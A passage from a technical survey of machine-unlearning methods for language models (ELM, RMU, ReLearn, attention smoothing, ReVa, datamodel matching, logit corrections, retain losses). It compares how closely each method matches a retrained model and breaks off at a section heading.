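ELM and RMU removed about the same amount of knowledge, but ELM's answers were much closer to ordinary text. The fluency term in ELM's training loss accounts for most of that advantage, since without it ELM's perplexity was higher than RMU's. Training on random Wikipedia text also gave fairly low perplexity, but the answers tended to be unrelated to the question.

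A 2025 revision of the paper makes the fluency loss optional. On Qwen2.5-32B, perplexity was 4.8 with it and 5.1 without it, and on Llama-3-70B it was 4.8 with it and 4.3 without it. In both models, accuracy on the biology questions still fell from over 82% to about 33%. Gandikota and colleagues suggest larger models are better at classifying their own text, so the erase loss alone gives them a precise enough target.

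ELM's advantage over RMU does not hold for every model. On Llama-3-8B, RMU's answers had a perplexity of 4.1 and ELM's 4.5, while the original model's had 9.1. On the chat version, the figures were 3.0 for RMU, 7.4 for ELM and 3.6 for the original. This may be partly because RMU removed far less knowledge from these two models than ELM did. But a perplexity less than half the original's is little evidence of natural writing, because repetitive text is also easy to predict.

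ELM's answers also contain distinctive traces. For smaller models, the fluency training inserts a sentence that calls the concept harmful and suggests a more enjoyable subject, and the trained Zephyr model learned to do the same. Asked about a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus, it wrote "Ew", proposed something "more fun and carefree" and switched to computer viruses and video games. The same answer includes speculation about what "the novice writer" knows, which apparently comes from the novice introduction. A question about cloned viral DNA produced a page of motivational quotations. The sentences are readable, but anyone who asked a few biology questions would notice that the model had been altered.

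An observer with the weights can find more evidence of unlearning. In models trained with RMU or ELM, forget-set text produces unusually large or small activations in the early layers. These return to normal by the middle layers with ELM but stay abnormal throughout with RMU, which Gandikota and colleagues think may explain RMU's poor fluency. Fine-tuning the Zephyr model unlearned with ELM on the forget set also restored some of the knowledge, raising its biology score from 29.7% to 42.2%.

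### Replacement answers and weaker attention

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses another language model to write the replacement answers. It attributes the gibberish of gradient ascent and NPO to a "probability seesaw", in which pushing down the correct tokens pushes up others indiscriminately. The method therefore uses only ordinary training, which makes chosen answers more likely. For each forget-set question, DeepSeek-V3 writes four kinds of variation, such as a rewording or a version with added context, and then a deliberately vague answer. If a question asks how fans can contact Priya Gupta, an invented person, the new answer mentions conventional electronic communication channels instead of an email address. DeepSeek-V3 also checks that the answers reveal nothing sensitive. The model being unlearned then trains on these pairs, general question-and-answer data and the retain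 set, with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

Xu and colleagues tested ReLearn on Llama-2-7B with KnowUnDo, a dataset of invented private details. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o rated ReLearn's answers to forget-set questions 4.94 for fluency and 4.10 for relevance. NPO combined with training on the retain set scored about 1.1 on both.

The experiment also shows that perplexity can be misleading. Gradient ascent with training on the retain set had a perplexity of 1.33, far better than the original model's 8.60, because its output consisted of easily predicted repetitions. GPT-4o rated the same output 1.01 for fluency. ReLearn had a worse perplexity, 13.23, but a nearly perfect fluency rating. A low perplexity under a second model, as in the ELM experiments, is therefore useful only alongside a check for repetition and relevance.

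Other methods interfere with attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. When a model recalls a fact, it often gives large weights to a few informative words in the question, such as a name. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, reduce those weights with a method called attention shifting. They find the important tokens by masking each one and measuring how the model's uncertainty changes. If $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 for important tokens and 0 for others, the target weight is

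$$\hat{a}_j = \frac{a_j\,(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_k a_k\,(1-\lambda m_k)}$$

If three tokens have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first is important, then $\lambda = 0.9$ gives new weights of 0.13, 0.65 and 0.22. Tan and colleagues train a small add-on to reproduce such weights on the forget set. On the retain set, they train it to slightly increase the attention on important tokens, so that other knowledge stays easy to retrieve.

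Attention smoothing flattens all the weights instead of picking out particular words. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, make a copy of the original model and divide its attention scores by a temperature $\tau$ above 1 before converting them into weights. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ as the usual matrices of an attention layer and $d$ as a fixed size, the layer computes

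$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\tau\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

A temperature of 2.3, chosen for removing ten TOFU authors, changes weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.09. The copy serves as a teacher, and the model being unlearned trains to match the copy's token probabilities on the forget set.

This works because facts depend more on precise attention than grammar does. Zare Zade and colleagues had GPT-4o separate the words in TOFU answers that carry facts from function words such as "is" and "the". As they raised the temperature, the teacher became worse at predicting both, but its loss on factual words rose much faster. At very high temperatures, each token averages everything before it and the text becomes incoherent, so the developer has to find a temperature that impairs factual recall but keeps the text fluent. Results on TOFU changed little between temperatures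 of 2.0 and 2.8, which suggests that the exact value doesn't matter much.

### Inventing an answer, admitting ignorance or refusing

These methods produce different kinds of fluent answer. Tan and colleagues asked models where the fictitious author Evelyn Desmet was born. The original answer was Brussels. Attention shifting produced "Nobody knows," while a competing method, which subtracts the logits of an assistant model trained on the forget set, produced "London."

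The method that answered London had a forget quality of 0.89, while attention shifting scored 0.17. Tan and colleagues argue that forget quality is the wrong standard because it assumes an unlearned model should behave like a retrained one. In medicine or law, they say, a refusal or a minimal answer is safer than a plausible mistake. This is a good reason to prefer their model's behaviour, but it replaces indistinguishability with a different goal. "Nobody knows" also isn't quite an honest admission of ignorance, since it makes a claim about everyone. Attention shifting sometimes damages the text too, as when the model was asked about another author's date of birth and began a normal sentence, then produced garbled output.

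Gu and colleagues aim for honest unlearning, in which a model keeps its other knowledge, really loses the forget set and consistently says that it doesn't know. They explicitly reject invented substitutes like those Eldan and Russinovich trained their model to give. In one of their examples, an RMU model was asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn for its cardiovascular risks, and made up a description of the drug.

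To measure honesty, they put WMDP biology questions to each model and counted the answers that refused or expressed ignorance. They then asked a follow-up question wherever the model had done so. The second column of the table counts only questions on which the model declined both times:

| Model | Declined at first | Declined both times |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
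| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

BLUR is another method that disrupts the activations on forget-set text. ReVa, which Gu and colleagues propose, is a short second stage of training. They take 20 prompts that the RMU model happened to decline and extract the direction in its activations that goes with declining. They then train with the forget loss of RMU, using this direction $r$ in place of the random one:

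$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget set}}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,r \rVert^2$$

The activations so lead to a meaningful response instead of noise. ReVa does better mainly on the second question, where training on "I don't know" answers often failed. When ReVa is applied after RMU, the model still does not consistently admit ignorance for more than half of the questions.

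A model can also say it doesn't know something that it does know. When Gu and colleagues trained a model to say "I don't know" without first removing the knowledge, it declined many open questions but kept high accuracy on the multiple-choice ones. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO picked "I don't know" very often when it was offered as a fifth option, but they picked "I like the weather in California" about as often when it took that place. These models were avoiding the first four letters. When the experimenters shuffled the options, models unlearned with NPO chose "I don't know" 19% of the time, about what guessing would give.

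A model that never learned the content might invent an answer, admit ignorance or refuse, depending on the rest of its training. In TOFU, such a model invents an answer, because it has learned from thousands of question-and-answer pairs that questions about authors get specific, confident answers. It would give an answer like "London" rather than ReLearn's evasive phrases or attention shifting's "Nobody knows".

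A chatbot trained to admit when it is unsure might well say "I don't know" about a missing subject, as it does about other obscure subjects. It might also refuse an obviously dangerous request, because it can recognise the danger without knowing the answer. But most WMDP questions read like ordinary technical questions, and the original model in the ReVa experiments declined fewer than 2% of them. If a version never trained on the content declined equally rarely, an observer could identify the model treated with RMU and ReVa about 80% of the time just from whether it declined one question. Gu and colleagues did not have a never-trained model, so the true figure could be lower. A developer who wants a match could start by checking how the original model responds to similarly difficult subjects that it doesn't know. A later section covers how models trained on filtered data answer in the missing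 domain.

Scores that reward forgetting can lead developers to make a model less like one that never learned the content. Zare Zade and colleagues combined attention smoothing with refusal training and raised their forgetting score for twenty TOFU authors from about 79 to 87. A TOFU model never trained on those authors doesn't refuse, so the unlearned model probably became less like it as the score rose.

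### Fluent answers from a model that still differs

Attention smoothing offers one of the few direct comparisons between a method built for coherent output and a retrained model. Zare Zade and colleagues ran it on both parts of MUSE. The table gives the results for the version that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original's:

| | Verbatim overlap | Knowledge overlap | Privacy leakage |
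|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Books: original model | 99.7 | 47.1 | −57.3 |
| Books: retrained model | 14.4 | 30.3 | 0.0 |
| Books: attention smoothing | 5.3 | 28.6 | −51.0 |
| News: original model | 57.9 | 64.4 | −99.8 |
| News: retrained model | 20.2 | 32.8 | 0.0 |
| News: attention smoothing | 8.8 | 46.8 | 59.6 |

On the Harry Potter books, the unlearned model answered questions about as badly as the retrained one, but its privacy leakage barely moved from the original model's value. It still showed more signs of having been trained on the passages than the retrained model did. On the news articles, the leakage changed sign, so the unlearned model showed fewer signs of having been trained on the articles than the retrained model did, even though it retained more knowledge of them. In both cases it reproduced less of the text word for word than the retrained model did, and someone who read only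 its answers might not notice any of these differences.

Fine-tuning can also distinguish an unlearned model from one that never learned the content. *TOFU* models trained to say "I don't know" can sound fluent, but *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that they, like models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, quickly regain the removed knowledge when trained on the forget set again. The paper's method, DareU, slows this relearning, but a model retrained without the forget set relearns even more slowly.

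## Matching the outputs of a model that never saw the data

A fluent answer can still differ from the one a never-trained model would give. To close that gap, a developer would train directly towards the never-trained model's outputs. With $\pi_N$ for the never-trained model and $\pi_\theta$ for the model being unlearned, the ideal objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_N(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

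where the average runs over prompts $x$ from both the forget set and the retain set.

The objective is circular, because a developer who had a model that never saw the data would not need unlearning. But Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attribute-to-Delete* that the training needs only that model's outputs on a limited number of inputs, so a developer who could estimate those outputs with little compute would not need the model itself.

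Researchers have tried to estimate the outputs of a model that never saw the data by using data attribution, held-out data and pairs of small models. They have tested the small-model pairs on language models, but the other two approaches, in the form described here, have results only for image classifiers.

### What a target adds

Gradient ascent makes the forget set less probable but has no target for how improbable it should become, which Georgiev and colleagues call the missing targets problem. The right level differs between examples, because a model trained only on the retained data may predict one removed example well and another hardly at all. In TOFU experiments with Llama-2-7B, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* found that a retrained model's log-probabilities for the forgotten answers varied widely. Stopping gradient ascent at any single point will therefore leave some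 answers too probable and others too improbable.

Georgiev and colleagues first tested how much a target helps by assuming that the retrained model's outputs were available. They retrained image classifiers without the forget set, then fine-tuned the original classifiers to reproduce the retrained ones' logits on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. The fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, while retraining from scratch needed more than 60% of a full run to do as well on the forget set. A retain-set sample of about 4% of the data was enough to produce a match on most other retained images too, and further training rarely made a matched example worse.

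Matching must include the forget-set inputs. In a small linear model with 100 data points and 400 weights, Georgiev and colleagues removed five points and tried matching the never-trained model's outputs on only the other 95. This made almost no progress, because less than 0.01% of the necessary change to the weights lay in directions that the retained points could influence. A model can therefore agree with the never-trained one on all the retained data and still contain nearly everything it learned from the removed points.

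Output matching also works on language models when a model that never saw the data is available to match. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), fine-tuning the original model this way made its outputs agree almost perfectly with those of such a model, although the two still differ in how fast they relearn, as a later section shows.

### Datamodel matching

Georgiev and colleagues replace the true targets with predictions from a datamodel, a formula that predicts how a model's output would change if its training data changed. Theirs is linear. Each training example $i$ has a coefficient $\beta_i(x)$, which estimates how much its presence in the training data raises the output for input $x$. If $f_x(\theta_0)$ is the original model's output, the predicted output without the forget set $F$ is

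$$h(x) = f_x(\theta_0) - \sum_{i \in F} \beta_i(x)$$

Suppose the original classifier gives a photograph's correct label a score of 6.0, and three removed photographs have coefficients of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The predicted score without those three is 6.0 − 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.2, and the developer fine-tunes the classifier towards that score.

To estimate the coefficients, Georgiev and colleagues train many classifiers on random subsets of the data and fit a regression that predicts each output from which examples were in the subset. They then compute $h(x)$ for the forget set and a sample of the retain set, and fine-tune the original classifier to reproduce these values.

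They tested this on CIFAR-10 and a 17-class subset of ImageNet. For each image, they compared the spread of outputs across 100 unlearned classifiers with that across 100 retrained ones. The predicted targets worked nearly as well as the true ones and much better than gradient ascent or SCRUB, without lowering accuracy on retained or new images. The largest errors were on a minority of retained images, perhaps because the fine-tuning partly undid the original classifier's overfitting to them.

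The sum has to include the effect of related examples on one another. When Georgiev and colleagues kept only each photograph's effect on its own prediction, the method still worked for randomly chosen forget sets. It did worse when the removed photographs resembled each other, because each had also helped the classifier recognise the others. Real deletion requests tend to cover one person, one book or one subject, so the examples they remove usually resemble each other too.

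The figure of less than 5% excludes the computation needed to estimate the datamodels. Georgiev and colleagues treat this as one-time work to spread over many deletion requests, but they used between 1,000 and 40,000 retrained classifiers for it. A faster approximation called TRAK needed a thousandth of the computation and gave worse results, though they still beat those of the earlier methods. Georgiev and colleagues say that even the most efficient attribution methods need at least about as much computation as training the original model. Unlearning is supposed to avoid that much computation for a large language model, so the approach would save computation only after several requests.

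Another difficulty is that a language model has tens of thousands of outputs to predict at every position in a text, one for each possible token, whereas a ten-class image classifier has only ten per image. Georgiev and colleagues expect that a direct extension to language models would take too much computation.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* also uses attribution, but without predicting the retrained model's outputs. Its method, DareU, assumes that several data owners each contributed a dataset. The developer trains a small language model to classify responses by the owner whose data they came from, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the unlearned model for responses that the classifier does not attribute to the departing owner. One TOFU question asks which of an invented author's books most reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The original model's answer had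 an attribution score of 0.9998. A retrained model answered with a made-up title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", and scored 0.006, while a collapsed model repeated the word "keen" and scored 0.28. Lowering the attribution score therefore favours the retrained model's answer over the gibberish that lowering the log-probability would have favoured.

The classifier, though, measures resemblance rather than influence. Many answers could have an attribution score near zero, and the score does not determine how often a retrained model would give each one.

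### Held-out data as a pattern of not having seen something

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, look for the pattern of unfamiliarity in the original model itself. A classifier behaves differently on photographs it trained on and on new ones, so its predictions for new photographs indicate how it should treat the forget set. The method, ReGUn, needs a set of labelled images that the model never trained on. Each training step has four parts:

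1. Take a batch of forget-set images and count how many belong to each class.
2. Draw a batch of held-out images with the same number from each class.
3. Run the original classifier on the held-out batch and average its predicted probabilities.
4. Train the current classifier towards this average on the forget images, and towards the correct labels on a batch of retained images.

The only large computation added to ordinary fine-tuning is one pass of the original classifier over the held-out images, which a developer can run in advance.

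The table shows the results for Swin-T, a classifier with 28 million weights, after the removal of a random 10% of its training images. The dataset was Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The last two columns give the AUC of two membership attacks, for which 50% means that the attack cannot tell removed images from new ones:

| | Accuracy on removed images | Accuracy on new images | Stronger attack | Simpler attack |
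|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 100.0% | 61.0% | 86.4% | 94.7% |
| Retrained | 59.5% | 59.3% | 50.3% | 50.4% |
| ReGUn | 63.3% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 45.5% |

On average over these measures, ReGUn came closer to retraining than the nine other methods that Mirlach and colleagues tested in this setting. But its classifier was 6.5 points less accurate on new images than the retrained one, a gap an observer could notice without a membership attack. When they removed only 1% of the images, ReGUn overshot, lowering accuracy on the removed images to 52.9%, compared with 61.5% after retraining. The simpler attack's AUC of 40.5% also means the removed images looked less familiar than new ones.

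The shared target may explain some of the remaining differences. Every forget image in a batch has the same average as its target, even if the images show different things. If a batch contained ten classes in equal numbers and the classifier confidently recognised every held-out image, the average would be 10% for each class. A retrained classifier would instead recognise most of the removed cat photographs as cats. ReGUn's final predictions therefore depend on how the developer balances this target against the training on retained images.

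Because the original classifier had trained on the forget set, Mirlach and colleagues tested whether a retrained classifier would be a better source of targets. For randomly chosen forget sets, the results were about the same. The two classifiers disagreed on individual images, but averaging over the batch left only 3% to 11% of that disagreement. When the task was to remove a whole class, averaging did not remove the disagreement, and the retrained classifier was the better source.

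### A reference that knows too much

The trouble with whole classes would probably be worse for text, where a forget set usually covers one subject. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a language model on 100 papers about a toxin and has to remove 50 of them. Ten further papers, which the model never saw, serve as the held-out reference. The developer asks short factual questions about each group of papers, with these results:

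| | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Original model, questions on the 50 removed papers | 95% |
| Original model, questions on the ten held-out papers | 60% |
| Never-trained model, questions on the 50 removed papers | 40% |

The original model does well on the held-out papers because papers on one toxin repeat many of the same facts, and it learned some of those facts from the 50 papers it is supposed to unlearn. If the developer trains it to treat the removed papers like the held-out ones, it will answer about 60% of the questions correctly, which is 20 points too many. The formula for the best detector implies that an observer who knew both rates could recognise the model about 60% of the time from one answer and about 98% of the time from a hundred.

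The never-trained model still gets 40% right because the other 50 papers remain in its training data. That score is the correct target if the developer is honouring a deletion request from the researchers who wrote the removed papers. If the developer wants to eliminate knowledge of the toxin, the forget set is wrong, and even a perfect match with the never-trained model would leave too much of that knowledge.

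*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports this kind of overlap in language models. After one example was removed, the models could still answer questions from similar examples, and their answers shared many words with the correct ones. The scores stayed above those from before the model was fine-tuned on the material in all but one case, where the model had lost its basic ability to answer the questions.

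### Corrections from small models

The approach with the most evidence on language models uses small models to estimate the effect of the content on a large one. The developer trains one small model with the content and one without it. At every token, the difference between their logits corrects the large model's logits. If $q$ is the small model without the content, $p$ the one with it and $\pi_0$ the original large model, the corrected probability of token $t$ is

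$$\hat\pi(t \mid x) \propto \pi_0(t \mid x)\left(\frac{q(t \mid x)}{p(t \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose a question asks for an invented author's birthplace, the correct answer is Brussels, and only three cities are possible:

| | Brussels | London | Paris |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original large model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Small model with the content | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
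| Small model without it | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Corrected, strength 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Corrected, strength 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The small model learned the fact less firmly than the large one, so a correction of strength 1 is too weak. Strength 2 would be exactly right if the large and small never-trained models guessed in the same way. *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) proves the general version. If $\log(p/q)$ is always a fixed multiple $m$ of the corresponding logarithm for the large models, a strength of $1/m$ recovers the never-trained large model exactly.

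This assumes that one multiple fits every token and every prompt. The assumption fails when the large model learned a fact that the small one missed. The two small models then agree, so the correction is zero and no value of $\alpha$ removes the fact.

Suriyakumar and colleagues used pairs of 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to correct the 13-billion-parameter version. They fine-tuned one small model on the forget set and the other on the retain set. These are their results on the MUSE news articles:

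| | Verbatim overlap | Knowledge overlap | Privacy leakage | Knowledge overlap, retain set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrained model | 21.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 46.2 |
| Corrected logits | 20.5 | 36.4 | 9.6 | 43.9 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.0 | 28.8 | 64.6 | 34.3 |

The corrected model was close to the retrained one on all four measures, which no method in the earlier MUSE comparisons achieved. Its privacy leakage varied by several points between runs. Suriyakumar and colleagues also picked the best of four values of $\alpha$ using the benchmark results, some of which require a retrained model to compute. A developer without one would have to guess $\alpha$ or tune it on a similar forget set for which retraining is feasible.

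They also corrected the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 13-billion-parameter models. The corrected model scored about 62% on TOFU utility, compared with 45% for the retrained model. They count this as an improvement, but an observer could use the 17-point difference to tell the two models apart.

In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) got good results with smaller helpers of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters. On TOFU, they trained one helper on all the authors and the other on only the retained authors. Training one on each set would have made the helpers differ in amount of training as well as in the content they learned, because the retain set is about nine times larger than the forget set. A strength of about 1.5 brought the privacy scores closest to those of a retrained model on both TOFU and MUSE, and a broad range of settings gave scores statistically indistinguishable from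 the retrained model's. The method was less effective at stopping the model from reproducing news articles word for word.

Too strong a correction also introduces a new error. Merchant and Levy give the example of removing the 2008 financial crisis from a model to test how it would have made decisions before the crisis. If people at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, an over-corrected model would assign a lower probability. Merchant and Levy also tried blocking the $k$ tokens with the largest differences outright. Blocking gives some continuations a probability of exactly zero, which an ordinary language model doesn't do, so for the privacy tests they lowered those tokens' logits to a finite value instead.

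The two small models increase the computation for each answer by a fraction of about $2n/N$, where $n$ is the size of each small model and $N$ is the size of the large one. Two 1-billion-parameter models add about 3% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model, while the two 7-billion-parameter models in the first experiment more than doubled the computation of the 13-billion-parameter model.

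### Where the clean small model comes from

The correction needs a small model trained without the content. For the news articles, Suriyakumar and colleagues could start from the released Llama 2 models, because the articles appeared after those models' training data ended. They skipped the Harry Potter half of MUSE because they would have had to pretrain a Llama 2 without the books from scratch. Pretraining computation grows roughly in proportion to model size for the same amount of text, so pretraining two models, each a seventieth the size of the original, would take about 3% of the computation used to pretrain the original. A large developer could do that, but the TOFU and MUSE results all concern content that the models learned in fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the correction would work for content spread through pretraining.

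When no clean model was available, Suriyakumar and colleagues substituted a model that had gone through NPO. The correction then improved on NPO alone, but it helped little when the substitute came from a poorer method such as gradient ascent. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also works without a clean model. The method starts with two identical small models, one of which is trained until the combined system meets an unlearning objective such as gradient ascent. This requires only the large model's logits, so someone without access to its weights could use it. But the combined system inherits any flaw in the unlearning objective. With gradient ascent on TOFU, it gave the forgotten answers the same average probability as a retrained model, 15.2%, but its ROUGE score on the retained authors was 41.0, compared with 95.8 after retraining.

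*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* uses a single assistant model, built from the first few layers of the original. The assistant is trained to learn the forget set and to give every token equal probability on other text. The developer then subtracts its logits from the original model's. Training took less than a third as long as with the most competitive alternative, because the assistant has fewer than 20 million trainable weights. But the subtraction contains no information about what a never-trained model would answer. After a document about Isaac Newton was removed, the model first replied that Newton had never been born, and with more training that he was a fictional character. A model that had missed one document about Newton would not make either claim.

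All of these corrections leave the original weights unchanged, and Ren and colleagues class them as suppression. They can work for a hosted chatbot, but anyone who obtains the large model can run it without the correction. Merchant and Levy therefore also fine-tuned the large model to reproduce the corrected probabilities on the forget set, producing a single model that needs no helpers. This model kept most of the improvement on TOFU. When they sampled many answers to each question, the removed facts appeared about as rarely as they did in a retrained model's answers.

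### Forward and reverse KL when the reference is wrong

A developer who trains towards a stand-in reference $\pi_R$ can measure the distance in two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \text{KL}(\pi_R \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_R)$$

Forward and reverse KL correspond to the two halves of FADE, used here as training losses. Forward KL pushes the model to cover all of the reference model's answers. Reverse KL pushes it to avoid answers the reference almost never gives, but penalizes it little for dropping some of the reference's less common ones. ReGUn uses forward KL, which amounts to ordinary training with the reference's probabilities as labels. Merchant and Levy write their fine-tuning loss as reverse KL.

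Neither direction corrects a faulty reference. Both are zero when the model copies the reference exactly, mistakes included. The choice matters when something keeps the model from copying it, such as a retain loss or an early end to training. The table shows the penalty, in nats, for a model that departs from a mistaken reference on one answer and keeps the others in proportion:

| Mistake in the reference | Reference's probability | Model's probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
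|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| It still knows a removed fact | 10% | 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| It lacks an ordinary guess | 0.1% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.37 |

If the reference model retains some of the content to be forgotten, as in the toxin example, forward KL pushes the unlearned model harder to keep the leaked fact, so reverse KL is safer. If the reference's output distribution is too narrow, for instance because it refuses every question or because the logit correction was too strong, reverse KL pushes the unlearned model harder to drop guesses that a model never trained on the data would make, so forward KL is safer. A developer who cannot tell which error is more likely could add the two KL terms, as FADE does.

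## Keeping answers to unrelated prompts unchanged

On most prompts, the removed content has no bearing on the answer, so the original model's answer is a good estimate of what a model that never learned the content would say. The retain loss keeps the unlearned model close to the original on these prompts, but it does so reliably only for prompts similar to the examples in the retain set. On topics close to the removed one, the original model's answers may be the wrong target.

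### Three retain losses

The simplest retain loss is cross-entropy, the ordinary next-token loss, on retain text. It depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that came next. Suppose a retain text continues "The cat sat on the" with "mat", and the original model gives "mat" 50%, "sofa" 30% and "floor" 20%. Cross-entropy on this text is lowest when the model gives "mat" 100%, so further training on a small retain set can move the model away from the original even on that set.

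The second loss measures the KL divergence from the original model's predictions at every position $t$ of a retain text $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain set}}\Big[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

In the example, the loss is lowest when the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, so it constrains the whole distribution. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) uses this forward KL loss, while *CALIBURN* (2026) uses reverse KL and notes that the reference is usually the model before unlearning. ELM's retain loss also keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's.

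Activation matching, the retain loss in RMU, compares the updated model's activations on retain text with the original model's at a chosen layer. If the activations match exactly and the developer leaves all later layers unchanged, the outputs on that text cannot change. An approximate match gives a weaker guarantee, because the loss weights errors in every direction equally, while later layers may be sensitive to only some of them.

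*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compares the three losses alongside NPO, using gradients to estimate whether each training step helps or harms performance on other data. KL gave the strongest protection, cross-entropy also helped, and activation matching was unstable. But activation matching can work with the right settings. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used it on Zephyr-7B and kept MMLU at 56.6%, compared with 26.8% without the retain loss.

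### Why the protection is local

Each of these losses is an average over the retain texts, with no term for any other prompt. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If every retain example has the input (1, 0), the retain loss fixes $w_1$ but doesn't constrain $w_2$. Unlearning an example at (0, 1) might lower $w_2$ by 2. The retain outputs would stay the same, but the output for a new input at (1, 0.5) would fall by 1.

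In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) study logistic regression trained on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the whole retain set. They prove that, in the limit, the model agrees on average with a retrained one on every retained example. On a new input it can still differ, by an amount that depends on the input's component along the removed examples.

The choice of retain data therefore matters. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) tests unlearning with retain data from only one subject. On social-science questions, most methods lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, while the paper's own method lost less than 5.

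### Restricting the change

A developer can also limit which weights may change. A low-rank edit adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the two thin matrices contain about 1.6% as many numbers as the full one. When the layer receives activations $h$, its output changes by $BAh$, which is zero only if $Ah$ is zero. A low-rank edit restricts the kinds of change possible, but it still affects every prompt whose activations overlap with the directions in $A$.

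Editing a single layer may be too weak to remove the target knowledge. When Ling and colleagues restricted their method to one layer of Zephyr-7B, the model kept its other knowledge (MMLU stayed at 58.4%) because the edit removed hardly anything. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 63.2%, compared with 63.7% for the original model.

Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, freeze all the original weights and intervene on the activations instead:

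1. They run the model over the forget set and, in each of the last four layers, select the neurons whose average activation varies most from one example to the next.
2. They attach a small network, called a router, to each of these layers. For every token it produces a number between 0 and 1 for each selected neuron, called a gate, and multiplies the neuron's activation by it.
3. They train only the routers, with the loss $\bar w_F + \lambda(\bar w_R - 1)^2$, where $\bar w_F$ and $\bar w_R$ are the average gates on forget and retain text.

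When Prenkaj and colleagues removed twenty TOFU authors, the gates averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on forget text and 0.79 to 0.85 on retain text. The routers distinguished the two, but they also weakened the selected activations by 15% to 21% on text that should have passed unchanged. The loss depends only on average gate values, so it does not measure how this weakening affects the model's answers. They report a modest drop in MMLU on a benchmark about real people.

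Gating fewer neurons sometimes reduced model utility more. In a test of removing two TOFU authors from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, gating the top 5% of neurons lowered utility from 0.41 to 0.38, while gating only the top 1% lowered it to 0.08. Prenkaj and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the router closing the remaining gates harder. Deleting the routers restores the original model exactly, so the frozen weights must still contain the knowledge, although the researchers describe it as gone rather than hidden.

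### The same top answer with different probabilities

Papers usually check for side effects with MMLU, which counts only whether the correct letter has the highest probability of the four. Suppose the correct answer to a question is A:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Unlearned model | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Both models score the point on this question, but the total variation distance between their answer distributions is 0.30, so the best detector could identify which model produced a single sampled answer 65% of the time. An unchanged score on every question is therefore compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that unlearning can be detected from answers to unrelated prompts.

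The score also excludes all tokens other than the four answer letters. If the letters' combined probability fell from 99% to 1% and their ranking stayed the same, the model would almost never answer with a letter, but its MMLU score would not change. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that NPO preserves general ability about as well as activation-based methods on multiple-choice tests, but does much worse when the model has to write its own answers.

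MMLU questions also don't mention the removed subject. Ling and colleagues put a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. In this format, the original Zephyr-7B got 55.9% right, and the RMU version got 29.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its ordinary MMLU score had only fallen from 58.1% to 56.5%. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but wrote "This is a saaaa" when a preface mentioning biosecurity came before the same question.

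Their own method, RA², moves activations on forget text towards nearby activations from retain text instead of in a random direction. It scored 42.2% on the prefixed questions, with about the same ordinary MMLU score as RMU. When they pushed the activations away from the retain text instead, ordinary MMLU hardly changed but the prefixed score fell to 24.0%.

### How damage falls off with distance

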